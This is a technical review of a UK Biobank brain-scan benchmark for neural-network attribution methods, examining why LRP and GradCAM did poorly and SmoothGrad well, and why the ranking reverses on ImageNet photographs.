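### Building a target that belongs to one region

Earlier benchmarks for brain scans often inserted artificial lesions into the images, so that researchers knew where a correct map should be bright. Siegel and colleagues object that this changes the data, and that an explanation method might react to traces of the editing. They left the scans unedited and looked for prediction targets whose information is in one known region.

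UK Biobank supplies many regional measures for each scan, such as the volume of the left caudate. The benchmark uses ten of them:

- the average brightness of two deep nuclei, the pallidum and the putamen
- the volumes of the hippocampus, the caudate, the lateral ventricle and the brain stem
- the thickness of the cortex in the postcentral gyrus and the short insular gyrus
- the surface area of the gyrus rectus and the orbital gyrus

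The raw measures are poor targets because a network can predict them from proxy features. If a map for hippocampal volume highlights the ventricles, the network may have used the ventricles or the map may be wrong, and a benchmark needs to distinguish these cases.

The correction removes whatever the target shares with the rest of the brain. For the left hippocampus, Siegel and colleagues started from 99 measures of deep brain structures and left out those that describe the hippocampus itself. They then applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measures with a list of uncorrelated components, ordered by how much of the variation between people each one captures. One component might follow overall brain size, and another the loss of tissue with age. Next they fitted a linear regression that predicts hippocampal volume from the components. The residual is the corrected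 measure:

$$c = v - \Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,p_k\Big)$$

Here $v$ is the raw volume, $p_k$ is the person's value on component $k$, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_k$ are the regression coefficients, and $K$ is the number of components removed.

Suppose one person's left hippocampus measures 4.4 cubic centimetres, and the regression predicts 4.2 from the rest of the brain. The corrected value is the difference, +0.2. If a second person's measures 3.6 and the regression predicts 3.1, the corrected value is +0.5, which is higher even though the hippocampus is smaller. Head size no longer helps to predict the target, because the residuals of a linear regression don't correlate with the components used as its inputs.

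The researchers chose $K$ by eye. They raised it in steps, mapped the voxels whose brightness correlated with the corrected measure, and picked the value whose map best matched the target region. For the left hippocampus, the share of significantly correlated voxels in or near the region rose from 11 to 90 percent.

Siegel and colleagues report inconsistent values for $K$. In the text they give at most 75 components for the deep structures, but in their table they list between 120 and 175 for four of them, and 99 measures can't produce more than 99 components. For the cortex they started from 444 measures and removed up to 425 components. The corrected area of the gyrus rectus is therefore the small part that remains after removing what almost all the other cortical measures together can predict. They acknowledge that such a quantity is abstract and that its clinical meaning needs further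 study.

### The masking test

Correlation maps check one voxel at a time, but a network can combine many. Further networks were therefore trained on scans with the target region set to zero. If the rest of the brain carries no information about the corrected measure, these networks should fail to predict it. The table gives their $R^2$, the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for. An $R^2$ of 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone.

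| Target | Raw measure, $R^2$ | Corrected, $R^2$ | Corrected, region blanked, $R^2$ | Significant voxels near the region after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Caudate, volume | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 99% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 60% |
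| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 52% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 96% |
| Lateral ventricle, volume | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Brain stem, volume | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 45% |

With the target region blanked out, the networks learned almost nothing for nine of the ten targets. For the brain stem, $R^2$ fell only from 0.77 to 0.31. Siegel and colleagues attribute this to the brain stem's many connections and its large, distinct shape. Part of an unusually large brain stem may also have extended beyond the blanked area. Siegel and colleagues report true and false positive rates only for the eight targets other than the brain stem and the ventricle.

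The low percentages for the two thickness measures look worse than they are. The correlation analysis used 5,000 scans, so a correlation of about 0.07 was significant even after correcting for the number of voxels. A voxel with that correlation explains about half a percent of the variation, which is compatible with an $R^2$ of 0.00 after the region is removed.

A more serious problem is the size of the blanked area. Each region was widened by a margin before being set to zero, and the companion manuscript on the corrected measures gives this margin as 20 mm in one passage and 2 mm in another. A ball with the volume of the caudate, 4 cubic centimetres, grows to 7 cubic centimetres with a 2 mm margin and to about 110 with a 20 mm margin.

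With the narrow margin, the test shows that nothing beyond the region's immediate border predicts the corrected measure. The wide margin shows only that the signal lies somewhere in a zone that, for the caudate, also includes much of the putamen, the thalamus and the lateral ventricle. The benchmark's RMA scores are valid only with the narrow margin, because they count everything more than 2 mm outside the region as wrong. The false positive rates are valid with either margin, because they penalise only scores more than 20 mm away.

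Siegel and colleagues' code would settle the question, but their manuscript has placeholders where the links should be. They posted it on 4 August 2025 and, as of December 2026, appear not to have revised it or published it in a journal.

### Four stages, from one region to the whole brain

The corrected measures make up stage 1 of the benchmark. For the deep structures, the benchmark uses 36,608 scans for training and 4,576 for testing, and the numbers for the cortex are almost the same. The attribution maps come from three-dimensional ResNet-50s, while the masking test uses smaller ResNet-18s.

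Many diseases affect several places, so stage 2 combines corrected measures into two "artificial diseases". A person has the first if the area of the gyrus rectus is above the 60th percentile and the volume of the caudate is at or below the 40th. The second requires a thick postcentral gyrus and a small hippocampus. Stage 2 excludes everyone who fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles on either measure. That left about 29,000 people for each disease, a quarter of them patients.

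Labeling everyone healthy would be correct about 75 percent of the time. The trained networks reached 83 percent accuracy for the first disease and 80 percent for the second, so the maps for the second disease explain a classifier that is only slightly better than a constant answer. The mask for each disease combines its two regions, so RMA doesn't show whether a map highlights both.

Stage 3 uses real damage. A network predicted the total volume of white matter hyperintensities near the ventricles from T2 FLAIR scans, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Software outlines these bright spots to produce a different mask for each person. Here the authors did not correct the target, and they report no masking test. People with many lesions also tend to be older and have larger ventricles, so the network could again rely on proxy features. This is less likely than with the hippocampus because the lesions themselves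 are easy to see.

Stage 4 is age prediction, for which no mask exists. Siegel and colleagues ranked 101 brain regions by their scores in each map and compared the top 17 with 17 regions that Walhovd and colleagues had linked to ageing in a 2011 study of several samples. A random ranking would match about 3 of the 17. Five of the 17 are fluid spaces, including all the ventricles, so a method that just favours the borders of the ventricles would also match some. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that this stage tests plausibility.

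Before computing RMA, they also set every score below a map's 99th percentile to zero. They chose this cutoff because it gave nearly all methods their best results. When they instead picked the best cutoff for each method and task, the methods' ranking stayed the same.

### False positives in the LRP maps

A score more than 2 cm from the target region counts as a false positive if it exceeds the 99th percentile of the scores within 2 cm. The false positive rate is the share of cases with at least one such score. A rate of 0.72 therefore means that in 72 percent of cases, some distant place scored higher than almost everything near the target, not that 72 percent of the map is wrong.

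The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the four LRP rule sets, next to those for SmoothGrad.

| Target | LRP, lowest to highest | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.11–0.45 | 0.01 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 |
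| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.23–0.35 | 0.05 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 |

Every LRP rule set had a higher rate than SmoothGrad on every target. The gap was small for the gyrus rectus, where the best rule set reached 0.08, and very large for the short insular gyrus. SmoothGrad did poorly only on the postcentral gyrus, where its rate was 0.22.

Adding the flat rule in the first layer lowered the rate in all eight tasks, whether the other convolutional layers used z-plus or alpha-2-beta-1. For the hippocampus, the rate fell from 0.72 to 0.44 with z-plus and from 0.68 to 0.41 with alpha-2-beta-1. The flat rule divides up a score without using brightness, so some of the false positives may come from unusually bright or dark voxels. It also spreads each score evenly over a small block, which lowers isolated peaks wherever they are. The results don't separate these two effects.

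The rates are highest for the two thickness measures, which also have the most correlated voxels outside the target region, so weak proxies might have contributed. But they can't be the main explanation, because SmoothGrad's rate for the short insular gyrus was 0.04 on the same network and scans.

Many LRP maps for a structure on one side of the brain were bright on both sides. For the left hippocampus, 90 percent of the significant voxels lay near the structure itself, and the $R^2$ without it was 0.04. The right hippocampus therefore carried little usable information, unless the authors blanked both sides in that test. If they did, the right hippocampus could still be a real proxy for the left, provided the two share variation that no other structure has. The correction might have left this variation in, since in one account of the procedure the authors excluded the measures of both hippocampi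 from the components, though in another they mention excluding only the target.

LRP did much better when the target was the lateral ventricle or the brain stem, which both have sharp borders, but its maps still contained artefacts. Siegel and colleagues had planned to include an analysis of how sensitive LRP is to its settings but moved it to a separate manuscript, which doesn't seem to have appeared. The four preset composite rule sets are therefore the only ones with published results on these tasks.

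### Where GradCAM missed the target

The true positive rate is the share of scans in which the target ranks among the map's three highest-scoring regions. Each region is ranked by the 99th percentile of the scores inside it, so a small area of high scores is enough to rank a region highly. With about a hundred regions, random scores would put the target in the top three about 3 percent of the time.

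| Target | GradCAM, last layer | GradCAM, third block group | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.84 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
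| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.99 |

Last-layer GradCAM found the caudate in 84 percent of the scans and the putamen in none, although the two nuclei are neighbours of similar size. Zero is worse than chance, so other regions must have outranked the putamen in nearly every scan.

Coarse resolution could explain part of this. One cell of the last layer covers at least 16 cubic centimetres, enough for several deep structures, and after interpolation the target's neighbours may score slightly higher than the target itself. But coarse cells do not seem to be the main problem, because the smaller cells of the third block group did not help with every target. They raised the rate for the hippocampus from 0.06 to 0.65, but lowered it for the caudate from 0.84 to 0.08 and left the putamen at zero. Layers closer to the image did poorly on every target, with rates of at most 0.28 in the second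 block group and 0.05 in the first.

GradCAM's final ReLU, which discards evidence for a below-average value, can't explain the pattern on its own either. All eight tasks are regressions with the average set to zero, so the ReLU should harm them about equally, but the rates range from 0.00 to 0.84. A user can't predict from the task whether a GradCAM map will be usable, and with a new network there is no mask to check it against.

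### Methods that did well

SmoothGrad also had high RMA scores across the targets. It located white matter lesions better than any other method, and its ranking of regions for age prediction overlapped strongly with the list from the literature. Its lesion maps for single patients were less sharp than its maps of single regions. Siegel and colleagues report that SmoothGrad's advantage in RMA over every version of LRP and GradCAM is highly significant (p < 0.00001). But that test reflects variation between scans, and with thousands of scans even a small difference would be significant. Their summary charts don't show the size of the differences because each task is rescaled so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

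Input × Gradient also did well. It amounts to LRP with the basic rule in every layer, so the LRP failure comes from the composite rule sets, not from passing scores down through the network. Siegel and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call for rule sets designed for brain scans.

They prefer SmoothGrad to Input × Gradient and DeepLift because choosing a reference image for a brain is difficult, not because the scores clearly differ. The benchmark therefore supports a group of gradient-based methods more than it supports SmoothGrad in particular.

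The paper repeats the main analysis with a DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the feature maps of all earlier layers in its block. Prediction accuracy was similar, SmoothGrad again did well at every stage, and LRP and GradCAM again did poorly. The results are therefore not specific to ResNets, though this test used another convolutional network and the same scans and targets. The paper leaves out transformers because of the computation required. *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, a University of Tübingen project at the institute of several of the paper's authors, is due to run the same kind of benchmark on more architectures between 2026 and 2028.

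### Does the network need the rest of the brain?

A score outside the target region is not necessarily an error of the attribution method, although Siegel and colleagues treat it as one in their main text because the masking test found no information outside that region. The corrected volume of the hippocampus is its raw volume minus the volume predicted from the rest of the brain. A network that gets the difference right has to estimate both parts, and it may need information from the rest of the brain to estimate the second. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement.

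Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It is not associated with the target, but it helps a model remove noise from an input that is. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a reading of 140 means something different at 30 than at 80. A good model will therefore include age, although age alone does not help predict who has the disease.

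*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reduces the problem to two inputs:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad \hat{s} = x_1 - x_2$$

In the benchmark, $x_1$ corresponds to the raw volume of the hippocampus, $d$ to the part of that volume that follows from overall brain size and age, and $s$ to the local part that the network must predict. The input $x_2$ stands for the rest of the brain. Subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ recovers $s$ exactly, so the best weights are 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$.

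If $s$ and $d$ are independent and vary equally, the best linear predictions from each set of inputs have these values of $R^2$:

| Available inputs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1.00 |
| Only $x_1$ | 0.50 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0.00 |

Blanking $x_1$ reduces $R^2$ from 1 to 0, the same result as in the masking test, even though half of the model's accuracy depends on $x_2$. The masking test therefore shows that the target can't be predicted from the rest of the brain alone, but not that the network ignores the rest of the brain when the region is present.

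An accurate map gets a low RMA in this example. The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so a map of absolute gradients gives both inputs the same score. The mask contains only $x_1$, so the RMA is 0.5. If $d$ appears faintly in the second input, so that $x_2 = d/10$, the model needs a weight of −10 to cancel it. The RMA then falls to 1/11, or about 0.09, even though the map describes the model exactly. Haufe and colleagues point out that the weight of a suppressor can be arbitrarily large.

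They nevertheless count a score on a suppressor as an error. Haufe, who also co-wrote the brain benchmark paper, and his co-authors hold that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target, because otherwise a doctor may take a highlighted region for a sign of disease. They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor in any meaningful sense. In the two-input example, if $d$ rises by 1, both inputs rise by 1 and the output stays the same.

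Most popular methods fail this standard. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains why gradients fail. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, and the best model gives the suppressor a nonzero weight. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested many methods on artificial data and found that they did poorly when suppressors were present. Deletion tests don't detect this problem, because removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse.

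Siegel and colleagues respond similarly to the objection to their own benchmark. They regard suppressors as a rather technical aspect of model behaviour, and argue that in medicine a map should favour regions directly and meaningfully related to the target. They add that the situation is realistic, since a radiologist must also judge the size of a structure against the overall shrinkage of an ageing brain.

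This is a defensible view of what doctors need, but it changes what the benchmark measures. A map that correctly showed the network using the ventricles would score lower than one that left them out. The false positive rates therefore show that LRP highlights regions with no information about the target, but not that it misdescribes the network. The correction removes the ambiguity caused by proxy features, but makes it unclear whether a low score reflects a fault in the map or in the network.

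The new ambiguity matters more for some methods than others, and it explains GradCAM's failures least well. The network cannot predict the putamen's brightness without using the putamen, so a faithful map should give that region a high score, whatever else it highlights. Last-layer GradCAM ranked it in the top three in almost no scans, and the best of the other layers did so in only 28 percent. Suppressors with very large weights could push the putamen down the ranking, but they would have done the same in the SmoothGrad maps, where it ranked in the top three in 99 percent of scans.

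It is less clear whether suppressors explain LRP's distant scores. Gradients also give scores to suppressors, so if the networks relied on a few distant structures for context, SmoothGrad should have highlighted them too. In the two-input example with positive values, LRP's z-plus rule gives $x_2$ a score of zero because its contribution is negative. Suppressors of this simple kind would therefore hurt SmoothGrad more than LRP, but LRP did worse on the benchmark. This supports the benchmark paper's interpretation that LRP's distant scores are mostly artefacts.

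However, a deep network could estimate tissue loss across the brain from the ventricles, which are large, easy to see, and among the places where the LRP maps were bright. SmoothGrad could miss this if the network's response to the ventricles had levelled off. The network might also draw context from the whole brain, giving each voxel so little weight that no distant voxel's score stands out.

In a complementary masking test, Siegel and colleagues could blank everything except the hippocampus and its border, and train a network on what remains. If the $R^2$ stayed near 0.72, the ventricles would not be needed for that accuracy, and high LRP scores there would be much harder to defend. If it fell sharply, some of those scores could be faithful. They could also alter only the ventricles in the original scans and check whether the original network's predictions change. They report neither experiment.

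## The same methods on ImageNet: the reversed ranking and its possible causes

GradCAM and LRP might have done badly on brain scans because they are weak methods in general, or because they don't suit brain scans. To find out which, Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their ground truth was the 7,769 object outlines that cover at most half of the picture.

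The researchers used a two-dimensional ResNet-50 with pretrained ImageNet weights instead of training a network. Each method explained the score of the correct class. The researchers summed each pixel's scores across the three colour channels, set negative sums to zero and kept only the top 5 percent of pixels. They then widened each outline by 3 pixels and computed the RMA.

LRP and GradCAM scored high on the photographs and SmoothGrad scored lower, the opposite of the brain results. The size of the gap is unknown because Siegel and colleagues did not post the raw score tables with the manuscript. Their chart scales the scores from worst to best, as the chart for the brain tasks does, so three methods with RMAs of 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 would look the same as three with 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10.

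The paper's text describes the reversal for three groups of methods and gives no correlation between the full rankings. Even if the rankings were unrelated, the group that comes first on brain scans would come last on photographs one time in three. The reversal is therefore a good reason to suspect a systematic cause, but not strong evidence of one.

### The domain-mismatch hypothesis

Siegel and colleagues attribute the reversal to domain mismatch, meaning that GradCAM and the usual LRP rules rely on properties of photographs that brain scans lack. GradCAM relies on the network assembling objects from parts, and on those objects spanning several cells of the last layer. A network for brain scans may represent something as simple as a lesion in an earlier layer, where GradCAM's maps tend to be noisy and fragmented.

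Their own results don't fit the argument about size well. For each type of measure, such as volume or thickness, they labelled one target as small and one as large. On average, last-layer GradCAM ranked the small targets among its top three regions in 54 percent of scans and the large ones in 22 percent. All eight targets may be too small for the grid, but something else must explain why GradCAM found some of them and not others.

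For LRP, they suspect that choosing rules for their clean outlines built in a preference for sharp edges, which the deep nuclei lack. They suggest three specific mechanisms:

- The rules favour edges, which draws scores towards borders between tissue and fluid.
- The rules discard or shrink negative contributions, which may help to locate an object in a photograph but distorts the explanation of a regression.
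- Extremely bright or dark voxels amplify the scores that pass through them.

They blame the rules rather than the LRP framework, because Input × Gradient, which is LRP with the basic rule throughout, did well on the brain scans. They also discussed their implementation with Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, two of LRP's developers, which makes a simple mistake in applying LRP less likely than usual.

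The success of Input × Gradient also counts against extreme voxels as the main cause. That method multiplies each gradient by the voxel's value, so extreme values should inflate its scores too. One of the three proposed mechanisms, discarding negative contributions, depends on the task rather than the image domain. It could equally mislead someone who used LRP on a network that estimates a dog's weight from a photograph.

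### What else differed between the two tests

Siegel and colleagues changed many things besides the images. They repeated the brain tasks with a DenseNet-121 and compared several cutoffs for low scores in both domains, which might rule out some of the other explanations for the reversed ranking.

| Difference | Photographs | Brain scans | Methods it could favour | Do the checks settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
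| Task | Classification into 1,000 classes | Mostly regression | GradCAM and LRP on photographs, SmoothGrad on brains | No |
| Weights and training loss | Ready-made weights, cross-entropy | Newly trained weights, squared error or binary cross-entropy | Probably LRP on brains | No |
| Dimensions | 2D | 3D | GradCAM on photographs | No, both brain networks are 3D |
| Mask | Outline of the labelled object | Region needed for the prediction | GradCAM and LRP on photographs | No |
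| Negative scores | Set to zero | Made positive | GradCAM and LRP on photographs, SmoothGrad on brains | No |
| Smoothing | None reported | 4 mm filter | SmoothGrad and Input × Gradient on brains | No |
| Cutoff | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Sharply peaked maps on brains | Yes, for the cutoffs tested |
| DeepLift reference | Image of zeros | Average of 10,000 scans | DeepLift on brains | No, but it affects only DeepLift |

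The DenseNet check doesn't address the differences between the two tests, because the researchers used the DenseNet only on brains and processed its maps in the same way.

LRP and GradCAM also did poorly on the two artificial-disease brain tasks, which were classifications. This is some evidence that regression alone isn't the cause. But each of these classifiers has a single output node, whose value has to be negative for healthy people, so they are more like a regression than a choice between ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

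Regression also suits SmoothGrad, which works poorly when the network's output has levelled off. A classifier's output can easily level off once its confidence is high, but a network that predicts the volume of the caudate has to respond to every small difference in the caudate. Its gradient should therefore stay large, whatever kind of image it receives.

### Discarding negative scores

A negative score means different things in different methods. In an LRP map, it marks a pixel that counted against the class, so someone looking for a dog in the image can reasonably discard it. In a SmoothGrad map, it means only that brightening the pixel would lower the class score. If the dog is black, brightening it makes it less recognizable, so its most important pixels can have negative gradients.

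Suppose a black dog covers four pixels of a 4-by-4 picture, with gradients of −4, −3, −2 and 1. Six of the twelve background pixels have a gradient of 0.5 and six have −0.5. With absolute values, the dog's pixels sum to 10 out of a total of 16, an RMA of 0.63. With negative values set to zero, they sum to 1 out of 4, an RMA of 0.25, which is the chance level.

For a white dog with the opposite signs, dropping the negative values raises the RMA to 0.75. The gain is smaller than the loss, so the average over equal numbers of black and white dogs falls from 0.63 to 0.50. This step alone would make the same network with the same gradients look worse.

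Adding up the colour channels first can also hide a pixel's importance. If a network recognises a fox by its orange fur, a pixel might have a gradient of 3 for red and −3 for blue. The sum is 0, although the network is very sensitive to the pixel's colour. Brain scans have only one channel, so this can't happen there.

GradCAM loses nothing when negative scores are dropped, because its final ReLU has already removed them, and LRP's positive-only rules lose little. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found evidence of this advantage in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They joined four photographs of different classes into a mosaic and measured how much of a map's positive score fell on the photograph of the class being explained. A uniform map would get 25 percent. At the pixel level, LRP with the z-plus rule did much better than the gradient-based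 methods. Rao and colleagues believe this is partly because they counted only positive scores and the z-plus rule favours positive contributions.

They also found that batch normalisation, a common type of layer that ResNets contain, makes the signs of Input × Gradient scores unreliable. The layer shifts its inputs to centre them on zero, so an input's sign is then a poor guide to whether it supports the class. In such a network, dropping negative scores removes a somewhat arbitrary part of an Input × Gradient map, whereas taking absolute values keeps all of it.

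### Smoothing, cutoffs and the size of the target

Siegel and colleagues blurred the brain maps with a filter 4 mm wide but report no such step for the photographs. GradCAM maps are already smooth, so the filter mainly helps noisy methods. If the noise were independent from voxel to voxel, the filter would reduce its fluctuations by a factor of about 15 in three dimensions, compared with 6 for a filter 4 pixels wide in a photograph. Since the researchers take absolute values first, the noise can't cancel to zero, but the filter flattens isolated peaks, which the cutoff can then remove.

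Blurring the maps can by itself change which method performs best on photographs. Rao and colleagues found that blurring the maps from Integrated Gradients on VGG-19, a network without batch normalisation, made them better than GradCAM's at locating the right photograph, though they had been much worse before. Blurring also greatly improved Input × Gradient on VGG-19, but not on networks with batch normalisation, where positive and negative scores had no clear spatial pattern for blurring to bring out.

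Their filter was much stronger than the one in the brain benchmark. It was about a third as wide as the mosaic, while the benchmark's 4 mm filter was about 2 percent as wide as a brain scan. The experiment therefore shows that smoothing can reverse a ranking, but it doesn't show that the 4 mm filter caused the reversal here.

The effect of the cutoff depends on the size of the target. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the top 5 percent is about 2,500 pixels. A dog that fills a quarter of the picture covers about 12,500, so a broad blob anywhere inside the dog can get a perfect RMA. In a brain scan, the top 1 percent of the full grid is about 72,000 voxels, while the caudate mask with its 2 mm margin has only about 7,000. A blob with equal scores in all 72,000 voxels would get an RMA of at most 0.1, even if it were centred on the caudate.

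GradCAM's blurred maps thus barely affected its results on photographs but made them much worse on brain scans. The threshold check doesn't remove this imbalance, because Siegel and colleagues tested no cutoff above the 99th percentile, where they considered the maps too sparse to interpret. Keeping only as many voxels as the caudate mask contains would have required a cutoff at roughly the 99.9th percentile.

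The cutoff could explain some of the gap in RMA, but not location errors such as GradCAM's failure to locate the putamen.

### Why LRP is awkward for an output near zero

*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) explains that LRP's scores add up to the prediction if bias terms play no part. This makes sense for a class score, where a high value means a lot of evidence. In the brain tasks, however, a prediction of zero means an average person. A network may rely on an average hippocampus as much as on an unusual one, but for the average one, LRP's scores must add up to almost zero.

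For example, the last layer might produce an output of 0.01 by adding contributions of 5.00 and −4.99. The basic rule divides each contribution by their sum, so the first gets 500 times the output and the second gets −499 times. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) says the epsilon term keeps scores from growing too large when a denominator is close to zero. With a single output node, the term shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so it has no effect once the researchers rescale the map.

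The trouble may come in the layers below, where LRP's positive-only rules tend to produce nearly the same pattern whichever neuron they start from. The scores of 5.00 and −4.99 then produce almost equal and opposite copies of this pattern, which nearly cancel. This leaves mainly the small difference between the two maps, which should contain the information about the hippocampus.

If a person's output is 2, from contributions of 5 and −3, two full copies of the shared pattern remain and could easily hide the small difference. If so, LRP's false positives should be more common in people far from the average. Siegel and colleagues could check this with the maps they already have.

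A gradient does not have this problem because it depends on how the output changes, not on the output's value. *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (2019) concludes that the original LRP rules are not well suited to regression and calls for a version developed for it, although it notes that researchers in other fields have used LRP for regression. The weakness came up in work on images of the Earth's climate well before the brain benchmark.

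### Training loss and pretraining

Researchers usually apply attribution methods without considering how the network was trained. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) showed that changing only how the last layer is trained can greatly alter the attribution maps.

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which depends only on the differences between class scores. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give exactly the same probabilities as 15, 13 and 11. A last layer can therefore add the same weights to every class without changing any prediction:

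$$\frac{e^{y_c+\delta}}{\sum_k e^{y_k+\delta}} = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the score of class $c$, and $\delta$ is the amount added to all classes, which can differ from image to image. An attribution method that explains $y_c$ also explains $\delta$, although $\delta$ does not affect which class is chosen. Gairola and colleagues built two final layers that always make the same predictions. In a mosaic with a bighorn sheep, LRP put 65.7 percent of its positive attribution on the sheep's photograph with one layer and 11.9 percent with the other.

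Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom, because it is computed for each class separately and penalises a high score for a wrong class. Gairola and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs and retrained only its last layer, once with each loss. Accuracy was 75.5 percent with cross-entropy and 75.6 percent with binary cross-entropy. The table shows the average share of the positive score on the correct photograph.

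| Method | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 16% | 42% |
| Integrated Gradients | 14% | 28% |
| Input × Gradient | 10% | 18% |
| LRP | 9% | 32% |

LRP moved from last place to second on the same photographs and with the same features below the last layer, so the ranking can shift a lot without a change of image domain. The effect also varied with how the rest of the network was trained. When it was trained without labels, or on images paired with text, the new loss improved LRP by 18 to 40 percentage points but did not consistently improve GradCAM or Input × Gradient.

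Siegel and colleagues used weights trained with cross-entropy for the photographs. Their brain networks had one output node and used squared error or binary cross-entropy, neither of which leaves $\delta$ free. If the results of Gairola and colleagues carry over, the difference in loss should have helped LRP on the brain scans, which makes its failure there more surprising. The difference may, however, have lowered SmoothGrad's score on photographs, since the gradient of $y_c$ includes the gradient of $\delta$. Gairola and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad, so the size of this effect is unknown.

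They found that the pretraining method mattered less than the loss, and that no method was consistently best. But all their networks learned from photographs, so their results can't show how maps change when a network learns from 36,000 brain scans instead of more than a million photographs of objects.

### Does an object outline show what the network used?

Siegel and colleagues ran the masking test only for the brain targets. A high RMA on photographs may therefore partly reflect a tendency to highlight objects, whether or not the network relied on them.

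Rao and colleagues built a version of their mosaic test in which the right answer was certain. They connected each class output to only one of the four photographs, so the other three could not influence it. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight every object of that class.

GradCAM gives each feature map a single weight, so it highlighted both corners even though only one could affect the output. Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients made almost no errors, because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is zero. On photographs where the correct explanation was known, gradient-based methods were therefore more accurate than GradCAM, as they were on brain scans.

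This suggests that GradCAM's change of rank may come from the kind of mask, not the kind of image. However, the test is coarse because it doesn't check whether a map highlights the right part of the connected photograph. It also doesn't help explain LRP's change of rank, since LRP did almost perfectly too.

### Wrong domain or wrong settings?

LRP's performance on photographs depends heavily on one setting. Rao and colleagues used a rule whose parameter, gamma, gives extra weight to positive contributions. When gamma is zero, the rule is the epsilon rule, and as gamma grows, the rule approaches the z-plus rule. With gamma at 0.01 or below, LRP was poor at locating the right photograph, especially at the pixel level. It did well with gamma at the common value of 0.25, and also with the z-plus rule.

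On brains, the basic rule did well and the rule sets that favour positive contributions did badly. The two studies suggest that the best LRP settings differ between the domains. If so, "wrong settings" and "wrong domain" are partly the same explanation, because settings that researchers chose on photographs would be wrong for brains. But the studies also scored the maps differently. Rao and colleagues counted only positive scores, which favours high values of gamma, while Siegel and colleagues took absolute values for the brains.

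Rao and colleagues give a reason for LRP's success that might also explain its failure. Many methods locate objects well at the last convolutional layer of a network trained on photographs, where even Input × Gradient does about as well as GradCAM. LRP rules that favour positive contributions preserve the signs of that layer's scores when propagating them back to the pixels, so the final map largely keeps the layer's accurate localisation. It would presumably keep any errors in those scores too.

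In a brain network, the last layer may not represent a structure in the cell that matches its position, because every scan shows the same structures in the same places, which makes this less necessary. GradCAM would then point to the wrong place, and LRP might follow it. The brain results partly fit this idea. The average false positive rate of the LRP rule sets was 0.66 in the four tasks where last-layer GradCAM rarely found the target, and 0.29 in the four where it usually did.

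Eight tasks are too few to settle this, and some targets may be harder for both methods. Siegel and colleagues could test the idea by applying Input × Gradient to the last layer of the brain networks. If Input × Gradient also missed the putamen there, the cause would be what that layer represents, and new LRP rules for the layers below might not be enough.

### An experiment that would isolate the domain

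As a first step, Siegel and colleagues could rescore their existing maps without any new networks. For the photographs, they could take absolute values before adding up the colour channels and apply a filter whose width is proportional to the object's size. For the brain scans, they could set negative values to zero and leave out the filter. If SmoothGrad then beat LRP and GradCAM on photographs, or lost to them on brains, the processing of the maps would explain much of the reversal.

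A full test would keep everything the same except the images. Researchers could train one two-dimensional ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs and another on an equal number of single brain-scan slices. Each network would predict a number that depends on one known region. This could be the corrected size of the caudate in each brain slice. The photographs could show kitchens that all contain the same objects, and the network would predict the size of one particular object, corrected for whatever the rest of the scene can predict.

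A controlled comparison would repeat the masking test in both domains, with targets that cover the same share of the image. It would use the same loss, treatment of negative scores, filter and cutoff, and DeepLift's reference would be the average training image in both cases. Each network would need to be trained from several random starts, so that chance differences in training aren't mistaken for differences between domains.

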